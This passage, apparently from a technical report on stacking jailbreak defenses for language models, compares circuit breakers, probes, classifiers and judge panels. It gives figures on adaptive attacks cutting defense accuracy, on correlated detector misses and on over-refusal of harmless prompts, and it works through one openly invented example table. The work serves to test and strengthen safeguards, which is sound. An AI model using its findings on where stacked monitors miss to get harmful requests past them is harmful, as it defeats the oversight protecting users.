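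A later defense that combined predictions from several layers of a network and several image resolutions also proved vulnerable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) lowered its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on one standard image dataset and from 48% to 14% on another.

Anthropic's probe and classifier held up better against adaptive attackers, but those attackers could only submit prompts, whereas He and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model. The image results are a reason to worry about attackers with full access, but they don't show that diversity is useless against attackers who can only submit prompts.

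### Same and different mechanisms inside one model

Circuit breakers work inside the protected model, where defenses can affect one another as well as the input. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied combinations of internal defenses in LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images and text, but they did not test circuit breakers or external classifiers.

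They divided the defenses by their effect on refusals. Some, such as safety fine-tuning and reminders in the model's instructions, make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Others, such as having it first analyse the user's intention, mainly widen the gap between how it treats harmful and harmless requests. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests answered.

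| Defense | MM-SafetyBench | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% / 98% | 14% / 97% |
| Examples in the prompt | 15% / 97% | 37% / 95% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20% / 95% | 50% / 88% |
| Responsibility reminder | 12% / 96% | 32% / 96% |
| Intention analysis | 7% / 98% | 20% / 99% |
| Examples and fine-tuning (same mechanism) | 60% / 90% | 65% / 77% |
| Reminder and intention analysis (different) | 36% / 97% | 51% / 86% |
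| Fine-tuning and intention analysis (different) | 28% / 97% | 43% / 78% |

The pair that shared a mechanism blocked the most harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones than either method alone. The reminder with intention analysis struck a better balance on MM-SafetyBench, where it blocked three times as many harmful requests as the reminder alone and answered slightly more harmless ones. But combining different mechanisms didn't always help. On MOSSBench, fine-tuning with intention analysis blocked fewer harmful requests and answered fewer harmless ones than fine-tuning alone.

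The examples and fine-tuning together blocked 60% of harmful requests, more than the requests each missed separately can explain. Two filters that work separately and block 15% and 20% of harmful requests can together block at most 35%, even if they never catch the same one. Each defense must therefore have changed how the model responded to the other. Long and colleagues did not measure joint misses. A developer who adds an external classifier shouldn't expect a similar boost, and only a test of the combination can show the effect of combining circuit breakers with other internal defenses.

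### What a different detector costs

A different mechanism isn't necessarily expensive, since probes and pattern matching both need far less computation than a second language-model classifier.

Developers can save computation by running the second detector only on inputs that the first one flags, but detectors that fail differently can then miss more harmful inputs than detectors that fail together. Suppose each detector misses 10% of harmful inputs. If both check every input and either can block it, the system misses 1% of harmful inputs when the detectors' misses are independent and 10% when they always coincide. If the second checks only what the first flags, and the system blocks only what both flag, a harmful input gets through when either detector misses it. The system then misses 19% if the misses are independent and still 10% if they coincide. A low threshold for the first detector,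 as in Anthropic's system, reduces these misses.

False refusals also accumulate. Two detectors that each block 3% of harmless requests will together block between 3% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The ideal pair would miss different harmful inputs but refuse the same harmless ones. Goel and colleagues make a similar point about combining safety training methods, whose side effects would accumulate less if they were correlated. Detectors chosen for being different may well differ in both what they miss and what they wrongly refuse. Their combined refusals can be severe. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack, for example, refused 83 of 100 harmless benchmark prompts.

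A developer who adds a detector may have to raise every detector's threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests within a fixed limit, and each detector then misses more harmful requests. A fair comparison between adding a detector and improving an existing one keeps the total number of those refusals the same.

Another risk is accepting a weak detector because it is different. In Yang's pair of judges, the second judge missed 29 (49%) of the 59 dangerous actions that the first one missed. A detector whose misses were unrelated to the first judge's would therefore have to miss fewer than 49% of all dangerous actions to be a better addition than the second judge. The rules met this threshold with an overall miss rate of 13.4%, but their miss rate on unfamiliar actions was 52.9%. At that rate, they would have been a worse addition than the second judge, assuming the judges performed as before.

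### Selecting the next detector

A detector's accuracy does not reliably predict how much it will add to a stack. Yang tried adding several detectors to stacks of three judges and totaled the newly caught actions across the four possible stacks, so one action could count up to four times. With requests for human review counted as misses, the rule layer added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22, though the two had similar miss rates. Extra rules for cloud systems then lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but added no catches, because the judges already caught nearly everything the new rules did.

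A developer should therefore start by testing the current stack and every candidate detector on the same inputs, including many that get past the stack, since a candidate adds something only when it catches what the stack misses. If the stack contains circuit breakers, a candidate output classifier has to be tested on the answers of the model with circuit breakers, not those of the original model.

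In the invented example below, the stack consists of a circuit-breaker model and a classifier from the same family. Candidate A is another classifier from that family, and candidate B is a less accurate detector with a different mechanism. The test has 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

| | Present stack | A | B | B with a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed alone | 20 | 16 | 50 | 60 |
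| Harmful requests missed after adding it to the stack | – | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| Harmless requests refused alone | 6 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Harmless requests refused after adding it to the stack | – | 8 | 14 | 8 |

On its own, B misses three times as many harmful requests as A. But of the 20 harmful requests that already get past the stack, A misses 14 and B misses only 5. B also refuses more harmless requests, so the developer raises its threshold until the stack refuses 8 harmless requests with either detector added. With B, 6 harmful requests then get through, still fewer than half as many as with A.

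This result rests on only 20 misses, so the developer should check it on new requests before relying on it. The more candidates the developer compares on the same 20 misses, the more likely it is that the best one did well partly by chance.

The choice of grader can also distort the comparison. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. If the grader in a selection test is closely related to candidate A, it may overlook the same harmful answers that A does. Those answers are then not counted as misses, so A looks better than it is. Having people label a sample of the answers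 would help reveal this bias.

The next step is to attack the assembled system with each candidate in place, using the same search budget and several random seeds. The table isn't enough to predict the outcome, because an attacker may find B's mechanism easy to evade once there is a reason to try. If attacks succeeded on 18% of requests with B in the stack and 11% with A, A would be the better choice against adaptive attackers, despite its weaker result on the shared inputs.

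The developer should also run the complete system on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and count what it refuses, because circuit breakers and other internal defenses can interact with a new layer.

The measurements also stop being valid when a detector changes. Yang's main panel used Claude Sonnet 5, which missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate run, though it also raised far more false alarms. In the main run, the provider used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of another judge's 112 batches, and 36 of those changes showed up only in the logged version name. A developer who relies on an outside company's classifier should record which version answers each request and repeat the selection test whenever the version changes.
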